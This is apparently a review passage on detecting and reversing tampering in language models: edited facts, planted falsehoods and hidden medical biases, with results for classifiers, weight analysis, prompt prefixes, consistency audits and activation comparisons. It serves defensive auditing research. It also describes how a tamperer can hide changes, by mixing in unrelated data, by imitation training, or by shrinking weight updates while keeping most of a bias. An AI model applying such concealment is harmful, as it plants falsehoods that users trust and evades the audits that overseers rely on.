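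The table shows the classifier's F1 scores on CounterFact's false statements. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of edits caught, and guessing gives about 50. MALMEN, like MEND, uses a trained helper network to predict the weight changes. For the columns marked "transfer", the classifier was trained on edits with ZsRE facts and tested on an instruction-tuned version of the same model.

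| Editing method | GPT-J | GPT-J, transfer | GPT2-XL | GPT2-XL, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 90.7 | 89.6 | 92.7 | 90.8 |
| MEMIT | 77.9 | 76.8 | 74.5 | 72.7 |
| MEND | 59.4 | – | 53.6 | – |
| MALMEN | 62.0 | 25.9 | 67.7 | 6.8 |

The classifier transferred well for ROME and MEMIT but failed for MALMEN. Using the probabilities alone raised the MEND score on GPT2-XL from 54 to 73, so the activations sometimes made the classifier worse.

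In every test, the classifier was trained on the same editing method it was tested on. The researchers left unknown editing methods and facts planted by fine-tuning to future work. The classifier also needs a list of suspect facts, and the false-alarm problem applies fully. Its best result was on ROME edits to GPT-J with ZsRE facts, where 98.6% of alarms were correct and it caught 97.4% of edits. If half the test facts were edited, its false-alarm rate was about 1.4%, or 140 false alarms per 10,000 unedited facts. For MEMIT edits with CounterFact, the same calculation gives about 2,000.

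The classifier seems to respond to overconfidence rather than contradiction. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-2-XL gave the original answers an average probability of 4.5%, but gave the planted answers 87% after ROME edits. The difference was much smaller in Llama 3.2. Using ROME to insert a true fact would presumably have the same effect. In seven of the eight combinations of model and editing method, the classifier did better on ZsRE, whose answers are mostly true, than on CounterFact, whose answers are false. The classifier would therefore flag legitimate updates too.

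### Finding the edit in the weights

A successor to the classifier needs no list of suspect facts. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, put an edited weight matrix into a model, gave the model five meaningless tokens as input, and trained other weights in the same layer until the model produced the planted answer. After training on 600 edits, the four models they tested produced the planted answer for 91% to 99% of new ROME edits. For kinds of fact absent from the training edits, the range was 87% to almost 100%.

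This finds "London" but not "Space Needle", although knowing the planted answer greatly narrows the search. The main tests also used one edit per model. The practice edits presumably started from a clean copy of the model, and anyone with one can find changed weights more simply by subtracting its weights from those of the suspect model.

The same paper has a method that needs no training. It writes the edited matrix as a sum of simple patterns,

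W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

ordered from the strongest (the largest σ) to the weakest. A ROME edit adds one such pattern, and because the edit has to override what the model already stores, it tends to be strong. In GPT2-XL, the strongest pattern in the edited matrix closely matched the edit itself, with a cosine of 0.98. In Llama 3, the edit was spread over several strong patterns.

Youssef and colleagues removed up to 15 of the strongest patterns and checked whether the original answer came back. At the best setting for each model, it came back for 94% of edits in GPT2-XL, 80% in both GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% in Qwen2.5. Removing the patterns did not lower Llama 3's scores on six standard tests.

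To find out whether a matrix contains an edit, they removed between 0 and 15 patterns and counted how many different continuations the model gave for the same Wikipedia text. GPT-J averaged 1.37 with unedited weights and 2.46 with edited ones. The gap was smaller in Llama 3, at 1.36 and 1.84. These results show that an edit can affect a model's answers to unrelated text without making them wrong, but we can't tell from the averages how often the test would misjudge a single model.

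### Bringing back the old answer

These reversals are possible because direct edits often hide the old fact without erasing it. Holmov and colleagues used 3,000 ROME edits to train a single mask that sets about 10% of the weights in GPT-2-XL's edited matrix to zero. With the mask on, the model preferred the original answer again for 82% of new edits. Applying the mask before editing cut the edits' success rate from 98% to 38%.

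Their explanation is that the edit writes an unusually strong signal, later layers give it too much attention, and the old fact never reaches the output. This agrees with what He and colleagues suspected. It may also explain why the model doesn't adopt the consequences of the edited fact, since other questions can still draw on the old fact if the edit only overrides one answer.

An auditor without access to the weights may be able to recover an edited model's original answers through the prompt. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) searched for a short string of text that restores those answers when placed before a question. The search requires access to the model, but the finished string works through an ordinary chat interface. On facts outside the search, it recovered 49% of the original answers, averaged over three models and five editing methods. A prefix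 of freely chosen numbers instead of real words recovered 80%, but using one requires access to the model's input layer.

The number-based prefixes also worked on editing methods they had not been trained on, with average recovery between 74% and 83%. This is the best evidence of transfer to unseen methods, but all five methods share MEMIT's way of computing keys and values. The prefixes might not be able to undo edits made by a very different method.

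Another problem with using a prefix as a detector is that it changes answers in unedited models too. In an unedited GPT-J, one prefix raised the share of correct answers from 33% to 62%, so at least 29% of the answers changed. An auditor who treated every changed answer as a sign of tampering would raise at least 2,900 false alarms in 10,000 facts. The prefix is more useful for checking whether a known edit really removed something, such as private information.

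### Checking related answers against each other

A consistency audit asks several connected questions and looks for answers that can't all be true. If a model places Rome in France and the Colosseum in Italy, one of those answers is wrong, and the auditor can tell without knowing which one. The audit needs only a chat interface and a list of related questions. It works best on contained edits, which leave the old consequences in place.

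Contradictions are weaker evidence of tampering because models also contradict themselves without it. In Allen and colleagues' tests, models with no planted fact both verified and refuted the same claim about 30% of the time. Suppose a related question turns up an inconsistency 70% of the time for an edited fact and 30% for an unedited one. Each inconsistency then multiplies the odds that the fact was edited by 70/30, or about 2.3, and each consistent answer divides them by the same number. If one fact in 10,000 is edited, reaching even odds takes about 11 more inconsistent answers than consistent ones. For an edited fact, that means about 27 questions on average. Asking that many about all 10,000 facts would take 270,000 questions, so the method suits a short list of suspect facts.

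The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent, and a model that is confused about Rome may be confused about everything in it.

Asking the same question in another language is an easy way to run the audit. It could expose direct edits like those made to Baichuan, which rarely carried over between languages, but it would have missed the facts that Slocum and colleagues planted through documents.

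A consistency audit fails when a planted fact spreads in an orderly way. The better the model's other answers fit the falsehood, the fewer contradictions there are to find. Of the facts Slocum and colleagues planted, only the most far-fetched, such as the false law of gravity, were detectable. But orderly spread produces more false answers, so a check against an outside source, such as the medical knowledge graph used on the poisoned models, has more chances to find one.

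### Comparing a model with its original

Training on documents leaves a different kind of trace. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared fine-tuned models with their originals on text that had nothing to do with the training. They ran both models on 10,000 web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

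δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original).

The researchers then interpreted δ in two ways. First, they inserted it into a prompt that makes the model name what the numbers represent. For a model trained on false baking facts, the words included "culinary" and "masterful". Second, they added a multiple of δ to the model's activations while it wrote. When they asked the baking model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it produced something like the title of a baking manual.

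The study covered 33 models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, and 20 of these models had learned false facts from documents. An automated investigator based on GPT-5 received the words and altered texts from the activation results and could ask five questions. It identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An investigator that could ask 50 questions but didn't have the activation results identified it for 39%.

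The investigator scored 4 or more out of 5, which requires specific facts about the training, for only 30% of the models. It described the baking model as trained on technical culinary instruction, which is true but doesn't tell a user that the oven temperatures are wrong. The method also requires the weights of both models, although the original can be an early version from before the developer taught it to hold conversations.

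The method doesn't depend on the documents being false. Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every document is about baking, a model can predict them all slightly better by always making words about baking a little more likely. When Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the original model's, it predicted the training documents less well and, in two of three models, predicted ordinary text better. True documents about baking would probably leave the same trace.

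An auditor without the original model may still be able to tell what field the fine-tuning data came from. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) tested a classifier that chooses among five fields, such as medicine and mathematics. On datasets absent from its training, the classifier was right 64% of the time using the model's outputs, 61% using activations and 42% using statistics of the weight changes, compared with 20% for guessing. The weights were therefore less useful than the outputs, at least with these statistics. Identifying the field as medicine would not show whether the medical text was false.

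### Are the traces an artefact of narrow training?

Minder and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to models outside the laboratory. Their models trained on thousands of texts about one subject, whereas a commercial developer trains on many subjects at once. When they examined ordinary conversational training, they found little or no readable trace. A tamperer could also weaken the traces by adding unrelated text. Adding one web page for every ten false documents weakened them greatly, and when there were as many web pages as false documents, the investigator no longer reliably identified the subject. The models' belief in the planted facts also weakened, most clearly in Llama 3.2 1B.

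In later experiments, mixing hid less than this suggests. For *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to believe false baking facts, prefer Italian food or bring up submarines. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, which earlier comparisons had not done. Their main test used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. When they mixed in equal amounts of unrelated data, the oracle's accuracy fell substantially in two of eight comparisons, rose substantially in two, and hardly changed in the other four.

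How the model acquired the habit mattered more:

| How the model acquired the habit | Habit correctly identified (%) |
|---|---|
| Trained on it (average over all methods) | 41.1 |
| Trained on it as part of the developer's normal preference training | 10.8 |
| Imitated a model trained on example conversations | 28.9 |
| Imitated a model trained on documents | 21.7 |
| Imitated a model trained on pairs of better and worse answers | 5.6 |

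The imitating models learned from another model's answers and never saw the original documents. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that learning this way removes the unnatural style of the training text, which may be part of what the methods detect. A tamperer could easily do the same. However, all of these models have about a billion weights, and only one of the three habits involves false facts.

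Narrow training doesn't always leave a trace either. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B hidden medical biases, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients, by training it only on the choice of answer in multiple-choice questions. The activation differences contained almost no trace of the biases, even with no other data mixed into the training. They did find clear traces in those of Szablewski and colleagues' models that had learned the baking facts from documents.

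Mixing in ordinary conversations made the medical models easier to recognise in another way. Their written reasoning took on the style of the added data. With one dataset, 11% of their reasoning was in bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. Moving the weights part of the way back worked better:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_fine-tuned.

One model's age bias was about as strong at q = 0.8 as at full strength. As q fell, the model's reasoning became harder to distinguish from the original model's, and its medical accuracy recovered. Below about 0.6, the bias became too weak to count. Someone who wants to hide a change can therefore shrink the changes to the weights and keep most of the effect.

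Grafting reduces the drift but may not remove the activation differences. Nutter and colleagues' results come from questions and probes about what is real. The grafted weights still contain everything the base model learned from a narrow set of documents, so a comparison with the original might reveal the subject of those documents.

### Asking the model

The easiest test for tampering is to ask the model whether someone has changed it. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, telling a model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false had almost no effect on facts planted through documents. Those tests leave open whether models can recognise tampering when it is obvious.

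Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, tested 19 open models of up to 72 billion weights. While a model was answering a simple question, a program replaced every "the" in its answer with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", and the model continued from the altered text. Each model went through 10,100 trials, and three of the 19 also judged all the answers.

Between 62% and 97% of answers became incoherent or fixated on the odd word. From 1% (Phi-4) to 46% (Qwen2.5-14B) of answers remarked on the word, but fewer than 0.1% of all answers stated that a word had been replaced. The explanations were usually innocent, such as a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. One answer included an apology for writing "Rowboat" instead of "That's all!"

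Every model's predictions changed after a replacement. Cetoli measured surprisal, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token it produced. Average surprisal over the next eight tokens was between 0.06 and 0.54 higher than in the model's normal answer to the same question. A rise of 0.54 means the typical probability of a token fell by about 42%. The rise didn't predict what the models wrote. gpt-oss-20B had the largest increase but remarked on the odd word in only 13% of answers.

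The experiment had no matched control in which the program replaced "the" with a word that fits, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the odd words and how much from the interruption. None of the models was among the strongest available, and some ran in compressed form. Nobody told the models to look for tampering. Cetoli cites two studies that asked models whether someone had altered their reasoning, and both found modest detection rates. Direct questions are also a problem because models tend to say yes.

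An edited model has even less evidence of tampering. Surprisal rises at a replaced word because the word conflicts with what the model would have written. But a planted fact comes from the model's own weights, and ROME makes the planted answer more probable than the original one was, so surprisal at that answer falls. A monitor that looks for high surprisal would miss the planted fact because it would look like one of the model's most confident answers.
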